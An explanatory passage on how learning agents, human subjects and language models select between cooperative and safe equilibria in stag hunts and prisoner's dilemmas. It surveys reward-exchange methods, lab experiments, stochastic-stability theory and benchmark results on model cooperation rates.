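Xu and colleagues also tested the fairness objective on seven agents in Clean Up. When every agent maximised the whole group's result, groups with this objective collected about 120 apples per episode by the end of training, compared with about 40 for groups that maximised the sum. All seven agents harvested apples under the fairness objective, but only two did under the sum. With one of the two learning algorithms, groups collected the most apples at α = 0.7 and the fewest at α = 1.

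This seems to conflict with Willis and colleagues' finding that agents with a team reward learned to cooperate in Clean Up. But Xu and colleagues trained their agents for 300,000 steps in total, while Willis and colleagues trained theirs for 18 million at each stage. The fairness objective may mainly help agents learn faster, by making each agent's own reward count for more when that agent has few apples.

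### Exchanging reward differences

In other methods, agents adjust each other's rewards as they play. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) introduced one called DRIVE. After each round, an agent that did at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own average reward over the current stretch of training and sends back the difference. With two agents, the one that sent its reward adds the difference to it, and the neighbour subtracts the difference from its own reward.

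Suppose one agent in the running example keeps exploiting the other. The exploiter earns 6 and reports it. The exploited agent has been averaging 0, so it replies with 0 − 6 = −6. The exploiter's reward becomes 6 − 6 = 0, and the exploited agent's becomes 0 + 6 = 6. The exchange swaps T and S but leaves R and P unchanged, because both agents earn the same reward in those outcomes and the difference is zero. Greed is now 0 − 5 = −5 and fear is 3 − 6 = −3, so cooperation is dominant. A prosocial weight of 1 produces the same incentives.

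Swapping the two agents' rewards makes cooperation dominant in any prisoner's dilemma, because R is larger than S and T is larger than P. Mutual cooperation is then the only equilibrium, so the new game is a harmony game rather than a stag hunt, although Altmann and colleagues call it a coordination game.

The full swap happens only when exploitation persists. If the exploited agent has been averaging 5 from mutual cooperation, its reply to a first defection is 5 − 6 = −1. The defector then gets 5, the same as it would get by cooperating, and the cooperator gets 1. The penalty grows only as the exploited agent's average falls.

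The same paper gives the payoffs under two earlier methods. In Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), agents reward each other with tokens of a fixed value x, which changes T to T − x, R to R + 2x and S to S + x. Inequity aversion subtracts one multiple of T − S from the lone defector's payoff and another from the lone cooperator's. The table applies each method to the running example, using the settings from Altmann and colleagues' experiments.

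| Method | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATE, x = 1 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 1 | Stag hunt, p* = 1/2 |
| Inequity aversion, multiples of 0.05 and 5 | 5.7 | 5 | 3 | −30 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| DRIVE, persistent exploitation | 0 | 5 | 3 | 6 | Harmony |

MATE makes cooperation dominant in the running example only if tokens are worth more than 3. Inequity aversion can't make cooperation dominant at any setting, because the dislike of being worse off adds to the fear of cooperating alone. But a stronger dislike of being better off can remove greed and produce a stag hunt.

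The effect of a fixed token also depends on the scale of the rewards. If every payoff in the running example were ten times as large, a token worth 1 would leave the game a prisoner's dilemma, while DRIVE would still make cooperation dominant. Altmann and colleagues tested the effect of scale by changing the size of the rewards during training in four games with two to twelve agents, running each method 20 times. With constant rewards, agents using DRIVE and MATE cooperated at similar levels in the three larger games. With changing rewards, cooperation fell sharply under MATE in nearly every test, while under DRIVE it dropped only briefly, when one schedule brought the rewards close to zero.

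But DRIVE depends on honest reports. If every agent follows the protocol, exploiting a cooperator brings no advantage. In the running example, though, a defector that doesn't report its reward of 6 keeps all of it, which is more than the 5 it would earn by cooperating. Altmann and colleagues argue that an agent gains no stable advantage by not reporting, since it also gives up the benefits of the exchange. However, two cooperators with equal rewards gain nothing from the exchange, so the owner of a selfish agent has a reason to stop it from reporting unless someone can enforce the reports.

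## People learning to play stag hunts

Most of the learning programs described so far start with values their designers choose, but people come to a game with expectations about each other. These expectations matter more in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. In *Knowing me, knowing you*, Alshaikhmubarak, Hales and colleagues (2025) had people play the two games with randomly changing partners. Some saw both players' payoffs, and others saw only their own. At first, seeing both payoffs helped people reach the best joint outcome in either game. In the prisoner's dilemma, play then moved towards mutual defection with or without this information. In the stag hunt, which had a threshold of 2/3, the information affected choices in every round.

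### Sixteen games on one screen

In *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) varied the payoffs of a stag hunt more widely than earlier experiments had. They fixed R at 90 and P at 60 and combined four values of T with four values of S. In each of 15 rounds, 70 students at Brown University played all 16 games with one partner, whom they never met again. At the end, the computer picked one game from one round and paid each student $35 per 100 points earned in that game.

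Each cell gives the threshold p*, followed by the share of students who chose stag in the first and last rounds.

| | S = 40 | S = 30 | S = 20 | S = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T = 85** | 0.80: 60% → 50% | 0.86: 51% → 21% | 0.89: 39% → 11% | 0.91: 40% → 9% |
| **T = 65** | 0.44: 73% → 84% | 0.55: 56% → 36% | 0.62: 47% → 20% | 0.67: 44% → 10% |
| **T = 45** | 0.31: 84% → 96% | 0.40: 74% → 80% | 0.47: 59% → 40% | 0.53: 43% → 19% |
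| **T = 25** | 0.24: 84% → 97% | 0.32: 81% → 96% | 0.38: 73% → 91% | 0.43: 63% → 57% |

By the last round, a majority chose stag in only seven of the 16 games, although stag is payoff dominant in all of them. Risk dominance is a better guide, and matches the majority's choice in 14 games. But it doesn't explain why 97% chose stag in one game and 57% in another when stag is risk dominant in both. Fewer people ended up choosing stag in one game where it is risk dominant (T = 45, S = 20) than in one where hare is risk dominant (T = 85, S = 40).

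Dal Bó and colleagues compare games by the size of stag's basin of attraction, 1 − p*. Where stag was risk dominant, people hunted stag much more often when the basin was larger. Where hare was risk dominant, the basin's size made little difference, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemmas described earlier.

The average share of students choosing stag moved as simple belief learning predicts in 13 of the 16 games. In the other three, it started above the threshold by 1, 12 and 19 percentage points but still fell. These averages can hide differences between groups. In the game with T = 25 and S = 10, the share choosing stag rose above 90% in one of the four sessions and fell below 20% in another.

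Dislike of risk doesn't seem to explain the hare hunting. Another 70 students played the same games for lottery tickets, with each point adding one percentage point to their chance of winning $35. In theory, even someone who dislikes risk should then care only about the expected number of points. By the last round, these students' choices didn't differ significantly from the first group's in any game.

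Playing 16 games together affected choices. When Dal Bó and colleagues ran two of the games in separate sessions, students chose stag more often in both. In one of them, with T = 65 and S = 20, stag had fallen to 20% in the original experiment but rose to a high level when the game was played alone, even though hare is risk dominant. Adding three more actions to each game made little difference, so the number of options is probably not the reason. In the original experiment, students were initially more likely to choose stag in a game if its neighbours on the screen had lower thresholds, which suggests that the games influenced each other. The stakes also differed, because each choice had a 1 in 240 chance of counting when students played 16 games and a 1 in 15 chance when they played one.

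Dal Bó and colleagues also pooled data from eight earlier experiments with 970 participants. One of the games, which Schmidt and colleagues ran in 2003, is the T = 4 stag hunt in different units. In the first round, 47% of its 40 players hunted stag, well below the 75% threshold, and the share fell to 20% by the eighth round.

### The same threshold with a larger penalty

*Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck, 2001) compared three games with different penalties for choosing the wrong reply. All three had a threshold of 0.8, with R at 45 and S at 0. In each game, 64 players in eight groups played 75 rounds with random partners from their own group. The stag shares below come from the pooled data, which combine results from the first game with those from a later experiment that used the same payoffs.

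| Penalty | T | P | Gain from hunting stag | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 42 | 12 | 15(p − 0.8) | 75% | 71% |
| Medium | 40 | 20 | 25(p − 0.8) | 70% | 55% |
| Large | 35 | 40 | 50(p − 0.8) | 53% | 31% |

A player who expects 60% of partners to hunt stag should hunt hare in all three games. Hunting stag earns 3 points less on average in the first game, 5 less in the second and 10 less in the third. Battalio and colleagues call this difference the optimisation premium. When the premium was larger, players were more likely to choose the better reply and responded more strongly to what had happened in earlier rounds. Across the three games, stag fell from 62.5% of choices in the first round to 24% by round 75.

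For two learners using the simple policy gradient update, a larger penalty would speed up learning without changing where they end up. People also make errors, and they may make more when each error lowers their payoff only slightly. Suppose each person hunts stag with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g/10)), where g is the expected gain from doing so. If people keep responding in this way to the share of the population hunting stag, that share settles at about 33% in the first game, 17% in the second and 2% in the third. Games with the same threshold can therefore differ in both how fast people learn and how often they end up hunting stag.

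However, hare also became a steadier choice as the penalty changed across these games. Its two payoffs differed by 30 in the first game but by only 5 in the third, while stag's always differed by 45. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* separated the two changes. Raising the penalty had no effect on how often people chose each action if the range of hare's payoffs stayed the same relative to stag's. Making hare relatively steadier while holding the penalty constant sharply increased hare hunting. The experiment did confirm that a larger penalty makes people more responsive to past play, so the evidence that the penalty affects how people learn is stronger than the evidence that it affects which action they choose.

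### Weighing stag's payoff against hare's safety

The value of reaching the better equilibrium may matter too. In Battalio and colleagues' games, mutual stag was worth 33 more than mutual hare when the penalty was small and only 5 more when it was large. *Coordination in stag hunt games* (Silva, 2024) discusses two games from a 2022 experiment by Kendall that isolate this difference. They have the same threshold (0.54), optimisation premium and relative riskiness, but their payoffs give an R − P of 1 in the first game and 71 in the second. Over 75 rounds, stag play fell from 64% to 50% in the first and rose from 81% to 88% in the second.

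Silva proposes a measure called relative salience, which compares the attraction of stag's payoff with the attraction of hare's lower risk. Let h = (P − S)/(R − S) and t = (T − S)/(R − S), which put the payoffs on a scale where S is 0 and R is 1. Relative salience is then

σ = [e/(e + e^h)] / [e^h/(e^h + e^(1−t))]

The first bracket compares the payoff from mutual stag with that from mutual hare. The second compares what a player loses by deviating alone from mutual hare with what they lose by deviating alone from mutual stag. Players should favour stag when σ is above 1 and hare when it is below. In the T = 4 game, h is 0.6 and t is 0.8, so both brackets are about 0.60 and σ is exactly 1.

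Silva tested relative salience, σ, on ten experiments with 33 games and 182 sessions. Raising σ by 0.01 increased the probability of choosing stag by about 0.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.8 in the last. σ remained a significant predictor when paired with any competing measure, including the size of the basin. On average, σ had to be above about 1.15 for stag to remain the majority choice, while most players moved to hare whenever σ was below 1. This asymmetry fits the decline of stag in the T = 4 game.

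But the comparison only covers games where stag isn't risk dominant. Dal Bó and colleagues found that the basin's size matters least in these games, so the results don't show that relative salience is the better predictor for stag hunts in general. Even in games where σ differed from 1 by at least 5%, the model classified 73% of final choices correctly, only 9 percentage points more than predicting hare for everyone. In games where σ was closer to 1, it was not a significant predictor.

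### A different stag hunt every round

People are usually more willing to hunt stag at the start than at the end. Across Silva's sessions, the average stag share fell from 61% in the first round to 37% in the last. In an experiment that Cooper and colleagues published in 1992, the share fell from 57% to 3%.

*Strategic similarity and emergent conventions* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin, 2000) obtained a very different result by changing the payoffs every round. *Coordination and Transfer* (Cooper and Van Huyck, 2017) describes the design and repeats it. Hunting stag together paid 370, hunting it alone paid 0, and hare paid a random whole number from 1 to 369, whatever the partner did. The computer also added a random amount to every payoff and switched the positions of the two actions on the screen. Players could see the payoffs before choosing, but they couldn't rely on repeating "top row"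 or "bottom row" from the previous round.

In the original experiment, every group that settled on a convention settled on hunting stag, and none settled on hare or on following risk dominance. Cooper and Van Huyck had 12 groups of eight people play 75 rounds. In eight groups, at least 80% of choices in the last fifteen rounds were stag. Four of these groups chose only stag in those rounds, although hare was risk dominant in eight of the fifteen games.

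Part of the explanation is that the groups started out mostly hunting stag, with each choosing it between 75% and 93% of the time in the first fifteen rounds. Stag is the better choice in a game when the chance that a partner hunts stag is above a threshold, which equals the hare's value divided by 370 and averages one half across games. A player who expects 85% of partners to hunt stag should therefore do the same in about 85% of the games. People who treat the games as similar can keep hunting stag even when one round's payoffs make it a poor choice, and this reassures their partners. If the threshold is fixed at 0.8, a group that starts at 75% has no easier games in which stag is the better choice.

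The result also contrasts with Carlsson and van Damme's argument for risk dominance. Their argument assumes that players see the payoffs with slight errors, and players here saw them exactly, so the experiment doesn't refute it. But varying the payoffs was not enough to make people follow risk dominance.

Cooper and Van Huyck then asked whether people had learned a principle they could use in other games. The same groups of eight played a new game in which each person chose a number from 1 to 7 and earned most by matching a particular rank among the others' numbers, such as the lowest or the median. Everyone did best if all chose 7. Groups that had played the stag hunts chose higher numbers than groups that hadn't, especially if they had settled on stag. Their early stag hunt choices did little to predict how they played the new game, which suggests the improvement came from what they learned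 rather than from having more cooperative members.

This transfer had limits. In an earlier trial, two groups learned to hunt stag but soon fell back to the safe choice in a game where one person's low number reduced everyone's payoff. If each person has an 80% chance of cooperating, a stag hunter can be 80% confident in one partner, but the chance that seven people all cooperate is only 21%.

### Partners, stakes and rounds

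People in the same session influence each other, so 70 students in four sessions provide only four independent histories. This matters most in games where some groups may end up choosing stag and others hare. In Kendall's game with a small gain from mutual stag, one of the four sessions ended with everyone choosing stag, one with almost everyone choosing hare, and two with a nearly even split. An average of 50% describes only the two evenly split sessions well.

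In the pooled data, groups with a threshold of 0.8 tended to hunt stag more when experimenters matched players so that the same pairs could expect to meet more often. Players have a reason to teach a partner to hunt stag only if they might meet that partner again. *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) finds that two simulated learners who play each other repeatedly without knowing the payoffs can come to hunt stag together if they learn slowly and sometimes make mistakes.

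Fifteen rounds may be too few to show where a group will end up. In Dal Bó and colleagues' experiment, the effects of T and S on choices were still growing between rounds 8 and 15. The money at stake may also have been too small to make people think carefully about each game. With T = 85, a student who correctly expected the partner to hunt stag gained 5 points by also hunting stag, worth $1.75 if that choice counted. Each choice had a 1 in 240 chance of counting, so the average gain was less than one cent.

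Experimenters can study initial choices separately from learning by withholding feedback. *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026) withheld it for seven rounds of a stag hunt so that experience wouldn't affect the later part of the experiment. Jagau (2024) argues in *To Catch a Stag* that experiments have struggled to separate the effects of payoff and risk dominance from those of feedback and repetition. People also differ from the start. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025) found in *Coordination and Cooperation* that those who choose stag are more likely to cooperate in indefinitely repeated games, so a group's early choices may depend partly on who is in it.

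### A partner that learns too

Researchers can control a person's experience by replacing the partner with a program. Craig, Asher and colleagues (2013), in *Social contracts and human–computer interaction with simulated adapting agents*, had 40 students play 50 stag hunt games with each of five programs on a five-by-five grid. Four programs followed fixed rules: always hunt stag, always hunt hare, choose at random, or repeat a successful choice and change an unsuccessful one. The fifth learned from rewards and losses, starting afresh with each student. Catching the stag together earned each player 4 points, while the first to catch a hare earned 1. Each point was worth two cents.

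Students mostly hunted stag with the program that always did so and with the one that repeated successful choices. With the learning program, they fell into three clusters, catching mostly stags, mostly hares or a mixture. They scored about the same with it as with the random program but took more turns. In games they lost, they also followed less direct routes than with any other program. Craig and colleagues suggest that the students may have been trying to guide the program towards the stag or waiting for it to switch targets.

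The three clusters are consistent with early successes and failures pushing pairs towards different equilibria. But some students favoured the same prey with several programs, so their own habits may explain part of the difference. Habit alone is a less likely explanation for the three students who hunted mainly hares with the learning program but not with the other programs that could hunt stag. Players on a grid can also watch where their partner is heading and change course, which makes trying for the stag less risky than in a game with one simultaneous choice.

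## How a population can leave the safe equilibrium

Once nearly everyone in a stag hunt defects, ordinary learning keeps them defecting. Theorists have studied whether occasional mistakes, the way learners treat risk and explore, or the choice of partners could lead the population to cooperate.

### Counting mistakes

Suppose ten players play the T = 4 game with random partners from their group. One player at a time reconsiders, choosing the better reply to the group's current behaviour 90% of the time and the other action by mistake 10% of the time. Cooperating is the better reply only when at least eight of the ten cooperate, so a group in which everyone defects needs eight uncorrected mistakes before it can switch to cooperation. If everyone cooperates, three mistakes are enough to make defecting the better reply, because seven cooperators are below the 75% threshold. In the long run,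 the group spends about 59,000 times as long with everyone defecting as with everyone cooperating.

A state is stochastically stable if the share of time a population spends in it stays above zero as the mistake rate approaches zero. Here only universal defection is stochastically stable. In a group of N players, leaving defection takes about Np* mistakes and leaving cooperation takes about N(1 − p*), so in a large enough group the stochastically stable state is the risk-dominant equilibrium. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob published this kind of analysis in 1993. Peyton Young did so the same year, using a model in which players respond to a random sample of recent play and occasionally make mistakes.

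Mistakes favour cooperation when p* is below one half. In the running example, a bonus of 2.5 for cooperating sets p* at 1/4, so a group of ten needs three mistakes to leave defection and eight to leave cooperation. An outside party that can wait for mistakes to move the group therefore needs a bonus only slightly above 2, while making cooperation dominant takes a bonus above 3. Without a bonus, defecting is dominant, so mistakes can't lead to lasting cooperation.

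### When costly mistakes are rarer

The players above are equally likely to make a mistake however much payoff it loses them. In log-linear learning, which Lawrence Blume studied in 1993, mistakes that lose more payoff are less common. One player at a time reconsiders while the other repeats their last action. The reconsidering player chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × payoff), where β measures how sharply choices follow payoffs. At β = 0 both actions are equally likely, and at a very high β the player almost always chooses the better reply.

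Garrido-Merchán applies this rule to a stag hunt with R = 4, T = P = 3 and S = 1, where the threshold is 2/3. The long-run result follows from a potential function, which gives each outcome a number that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff when only that player switches. In this game the potential is 0 at mutual hare, −1 at mutual stag and −2 when only one player hunts stag. If one player leaves mutual hare, that player's payoff falls from 3 to 1 and the potential falls by 2. If the other player then switches to stag, the second player's payoff rises from 3 to 4 and the potential rises by 1.

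The share of time the pair spends at each outcome is proportional to e^(β × potential), so mutual hare is e^β times as common as mutual stag.

| β | Time at mutual stag | Time at mutual hare | Ratio of hare to stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26% | 43% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 12% | 85% | 7.4 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 99.995% | 22,000 |

In the T = 4 game, the two equilibria differ in potential by 2 instead of 1, so the ratio is e^(2β). *Path to Stochastic Stability* (2018) gives the general result that when players in a potential game use log-linear learning, only the outcomes with the highest potential are stochastically stable. In a symmetric stag hunt, the risk-dominant equilibrium has the highest potential. *Stochastic stability in spatial games* shows that in games with more than two actions, an action can be risk dominant in every pairwise comparison and still not be stochastically stable.

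Garrido-Merchán concludes that independent learners who keep exploring settle on the equilibrium that best withstands a partner's mistakes, and that more data or a larger network won't change this. The remedies he lists work by biasing the comparison between the actions. They include optimistic starting values and leniency, which means overlooking some of the low payoffs from failed attempts to cooperate.

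β need not be fixed either. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, studied a rule that gives the same long-run frequencies when both players are equally sensitive to payoffs. They then let sensitivity evolve, with more successful players leaving more offspring. In prisoner's dilemmas, it often rose without limit. In stag hunts, it often settled at a finite level, or the population split into groups with different sensitivities. This happened even though careful learning cost nothing. Evolution therefore need not produce learners precise enough for the risk-dominant outcome to take up nearly all of their time.

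### How long the change takes

Long-run frequencies don't show how long a population stays where it starts. For the ten players in the T = 4 game, we can calculate the exact average number of individual decisions before the group first crosses the threshold. The table also covers a larger group and a lower rate of mistakes.

| Group | Leaving universal defection | Leaving universal cooperation |
|---|---|---|
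| 10 players, 10% mistakes | 4 million decisions | 91 decisions |
| 18 players, 10% mistakes | 74 billion | 300 |
| 10 players, 1% mistakes | 290 trillion | 31,000 |

Waiting for accidents is therefore a poor way to escape defection in this game. The first wait in the table is about 400,000 decisions per player, which is feasible for some software but not for people. The loss of cooperation is much easier to observe. In the 75-round experiments described earlier, each group of eight made 600 choices, which would usually be enough for a cooperative group to cross the threshold if 10% of choices were mistakes.

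The objection that the wait is too long is strongest in large populations with a threshold near one half. If 100 players face a threshold of 0.45, universal cooperation is stochastically stable, but the population can leave universal defection only if 45 players cooperate by mistake at almost the same time. In practice, the starting point determines the outcome. Making mistakes rarer makes the long-run prediction more precise but lengthens the wait.

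The wait can be much shorter if players interact only with their neighbours. Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that players on a circle still spend most of their time hunting hare, but reach that state much faster than players who meet at random. Suppose each player in the T = 4 game has two neighbours. A cooperator with one defecting neighbour sees 50% cooperation, which is below the threshold, so it defects. Two adjacent defectors keep each other defecting, and defection can spread from them around a circle of any size. Cooperation can't spread this way, because the players at the edge of a cooperative cluster also have a defecting neighbour. Skyrms concludes that cooperation in small groups with local interaction can collapse very quickly.

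Local interaction can favour cooperation if players copy successful players instead of choosing the best reply to their neighbours. Skyrms describes work by Eshel, Sansone and Shaked in which players observe others well beyond the neighbours they play with. Cooperators inside a cluster meet only other cooperators and do well, so defectors who can see them start to cooperate too. A small cluster can then grow until it takes over the population.

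A central player can also shorten the time a population takes to leave the safe equilibrium. In a fable by Skyrms, everyone in a group plays with one person, the Huntsman. Everyone chooses the best reply to what their partners last did, but the Huntsman reconsiders much less often. If everyone is hunting hare and the Huntsman switches to stag by chance, the others follow, and by the time he reconsiders, stag is his best reply too. If he later switches to hare by chance, cooperation ends just as easily, so the group spends about half its time at each equilibrium. The size of the threshold no longer matters, because each player faces a partner whose behaviour rarely changes. This resembles the earlier finding that one prosocial agent helps most at the centre of a network.

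### Learners who seek risk

The 3/4 threshold in the T = 4 game assumes that players care only about average payoffs, but a player who likes risk will give more weight to the 5 from mutual cooperation.

Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, replaced the average payoff with

(1/λ) × log(average of e^(λ × payoff))

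A positive λ gives extra weight to high payoffs and a negative λ to low ones. As λ approaches zero, the measure approaches the ordinary average. The threshold becomes

p* = (e^(λP) − e^(λS)) / ((e^(λP) − e^(λS)) + (e^(λR) − e^(λT)))

For scale, the table shows how much a player with each λ would value a coin toss between 0 and 5, and the player's threshold in the T = 4 game.

| λ | Value of a coin toss between 0 and 5 | Threshold p* |
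|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.38 | 3.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4.3 | 0.17 |

Mohammadi and colleagues proved that every game of this kind has a critical λ. In a sufficiently large population, the only stochastically stable equilibrium is the payoff-dominant one when λ is above this value and the safe one when λ is below it. When all mistakes are equally likely, the critical value in the T = 4 game is about 0.38. There is also a critical value when mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer, though it can differ.

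Liking risk also shortens the wait. With λ = 1, a group of ten needs only two mistakes to leave defection, which takes about 31 decisions on average at a 10% mistake rate. But a player with this λ would give up a certain payoff of as much as 4.3 for a coin toss worth 2.5 on average, which is a very strong taste for risk. The number of mistakes needed still grows with the population, reaching 17 among 100 players. Mohammadi and colleagues' simulations don't show how long an escape takes, because they used a different game and started with an even split between the two actions.

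Attitudes to risk can't rescue cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because a dominant action has the higher value for every λ.

Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, tested the effect of risk aversion in a stag hunt on a nine-by-nine grid. Hunting stag together earned each agent 4, hunting it alone earned 0, and hare earned 2, which gives a threshold of one half. The least risk-averse agents learned to hunt stag, with team returns near 60 per episode. The most risk-averse learned to hunt hare and earned about 20. (The paper's formula makes a larger value of its risk parameter more averse, but its account of the experiments treats a smaller value as more averse.)

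The researchers then made one partner err some of the time by taking a fixed action, such as moving in one direction. Relative to what each team earned without errors, the hare hunters kept most of their return, while the stag hunters' return fell sharply. But a stag team that started at 60 would have to lose more than two-thirds of its return to do worse than a hare team at 20. The experiment shows which equilibrium agents learn from scratch, so it is only indirect evidence about whether they would leave hare after learning it.

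### Exploring when payoffs are low

In log-linear learning, a player is least likely to try stag when the partner hunts hare, because that is when trying stag lowers the player's payoff most. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025) introduces a rule that instead makes players explore more when they are earning less.

Each player holds a belief about the others and plays a nearly best reply to it for many rounds. The player sometimes tests the belief against what the others did and, if it fails, replaces it with a randomly chosen one. A player may even replace a belief that passes, with probability ξ^u, where ξ is a small number and u is the payoff the player expects. In Yang and Wu's example, mutual stag pays 4 and mutual hare pays 3. If ξ is 0.1, a player whose belief has passed replaces it with probability 1 in 10,000 at mutual stag and 1 in 1,000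 at mutual hare.

Yang and Wu proved that as ξ shrinks, players spend nearly all their time at the approximate equilibrium where the worst-off player does best. In their stag hunt, that is mutual stag, even though the threshold is 3/4 and hare is risk dominant. Fear doesn't enter the comparison because players don't need to accumulate enough mistakes to cross the threshold. When one player adopts a new belief, that player's behaviour can change enough to make everyone else's beliefs fail their tests. The players can then all draw new beliefs that lead them to hunt stag.

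The rule also allows the two players' exploration to depend on payoffs in different ways. This doesn't change which equilibrium is selected in a stag hunt, since both players prefer mutual stag. When the players prefer different equilibria, it can favour the one who is harder to satisfy. In another of Yang and Wu's examples, two players want to go out together, but one prefers opera and the other football. If the football fan explores slightly more at any given payoff, they end up at the football most of the time.

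A repeated prisoner's dilemma also has both good and bad equilibria, so the same kind of rule can lead players away from permanent defection. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) extends the result to games that continue over time, in which players may see only noisy signals of each other's actions. The paper applies it to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce, where the price falls as total output rises. If the firms are patient enough, remember enough and observe each other accurately enough, every stochastically stable outcome gives each firm more profit than competition would. If the firms are also identical, profits can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level.

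These results contradict the idea that persistent exploration always leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium, but they apply to a carefully designed rule. Players must hold their behaviour steady while they test their beliefs, and the tests must be very reliable. Under this rule too, rarer exploration means a longer wait to leave mutual hare. With ξ = 0.01, a player at mutual hare whose belief passes its test has a one-in-a-million chance of replacing it, and the new belief may not lead to stag.

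### Choosing whom to meet

So far, players have been unable to choose whom they meet. Skyrms and the mathematician Robin Pemantle studied a small group in which some members hunt stag, others hunt hare, and all learn whom to visit. Each player starts equally likely to visit any other. After every meeting, each of the two players becomes more likely to visit the other, in proportion to the payoff that player received.

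Suppose a stag hunter in a group of four starts with a weight of 1 on each of the others, only one of whom also hunts stag. Two stag hunters who meet get 4 each, a stag hunter who meets a hare hunter gets 0, and a hare hunter always gets 3. At first, the stag hunter has a 1/3 chance of choosing the other stag hunter. One successful hunt raises the weight on that partner to 5 and the chance to 5/7, or 71%. A second raises the chance to 82%. Meetings with hare hunters add nothing to the stag hunter's weights. Hare hunters get the same payoff whomever they meet, but stag hunters stop visiting them, so the hare hunters increasingly build up weight on each other.

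Stag hunters who meet only each other earn 4 a meeting, while hare hunters earn 3. If players occasionally copy whoever is doing best, the whole group can learn to hunt stag. The result depends on how quickly players learn whom to meet compared with how quickly they change what they hunt. When partner choice is much faster, stag hunters find each other before many of them switch to hare. When it is much slower, the group behaves as if meetings were random and probably ends up hunting hare. At intermediate speeds, either outcome is possible, depending partly on chance early on. If players instead choose the best reply to the last person they met, the group splits permanently into stag hunters and hare hunters, and the two types never meet each other.

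This process requires a few stag hunters at the start. Skyrms also describes a "secret handshake", an idea from the economist Arthur Robson. A few newcomers use a signal that nobody else uses, cooperate with anyone who sends it and defect against everyone else. They earn the same as defectors when they meet a defector and more when they meet each other, so they can spread from a very small number.

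Partner choice is harder in the prisoner's dilemma, because defectors have a reason to seek out cooperators. But if cooperators do meet each other often enough, it can change even that game. Suppose a share r of each player's meetings is with someone of the player's own type, and the rest are random. If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator's partner cooperates with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a defector's partner does so with probability (1 − r)x. In the running example, the gain from cooperating is therefore

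5r − 3 + 2(1 − r)x

Setting x to 1 gives greed of 1 − 3r, and setting it to 0 gives fear of 3 − 5r. When r is between 1/3 and 3/5, cooperation and defection are both stable, so the population faces a stag hunt. In that range, cooperation grows only if its starting share is above the threshold (3 − 5r)/(2 − 2r). When r is above 3/5, cooperation grows from any starting share.

| Share of meetings with own type, r | Threshold, running example | Threshold, T = 4 stag hunt |
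|---|---|---|
| 0 | none; defection always grows | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | none; defection always grows | 0.63 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The lower limit of 1/3 is also the smallest probability of another round at which trigger is an equilibrium in the repeated game. Both equal (T − R)/(T − P), because in both cases a defector in a cooperative population sometimes faces defection in return. Skyrms argues that every explanation of cooperation in a genuine prisoner's dilemma, including repetition, relies on cooperators meeting cooperation more often than defectors do.

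The upper limit of 3/5 is the same in both games because a rare cooperator earns 5r and a defector among defectors earns 3. So in either game, a few cooperators can start to spread if more than 60% of their meetings are with each other. If players later go back to meeting at random, cooperation survives in the T = 4 game as long as more than 75% of the population cooperates by then. In the running example, cooperation collapses once r falls below 1/3, even if almost everyone has been cooperating.

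## Language models given both games

A language model learns by predicting text that includes many descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, so it can choose a move in either game before receiving any payoff. Researchers use "learning" for three processes in these models. The first is this initial training, which gives the model tendencies that show in its first move. The second happens during a game, when the model can adjust to earlier moves because they appear in its prompt, although its weights, the numbers that training sets, stay the same. The third is further training with the game's payoffs as rewards, which changes the weights.

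A clean test of whether a model responds to payoffs would keep the wording fixed and change one number. Suppose a model is given the running example, then the same prompt with T lowered from 6 to 4. If it maximizes only its own points, its prediction of its partner's move should affect its choice only in the second game. No study below reports exactly this comparison, so separating the effect of the payoffs from that of the wording takes some work.

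### The same models in both games

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 490 prisoner's dilemmas and 317 stag hunts, presented as high-stakes stories that GPT-5.1 wrote from a catalogue of AI risks. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same decision. The stories describe the outcomes in words, without numbers. Each model made a single choice in each role, so in effect it played against itself.

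Cooperation averaged 47% in the prisoner's dilemmas and 57% in the stag hunts, but individual models differed far more than these averages suggest:

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66% | 39% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
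| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% |

Nine models cooperated more in the stag hunts than in the prisoner's dilemmas, five cooperated less, and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated equally often in both. Gemini 3 Flash played most like a self-interested player who trusts its partner, while Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2 look like self-interested players who don't trust their partners.

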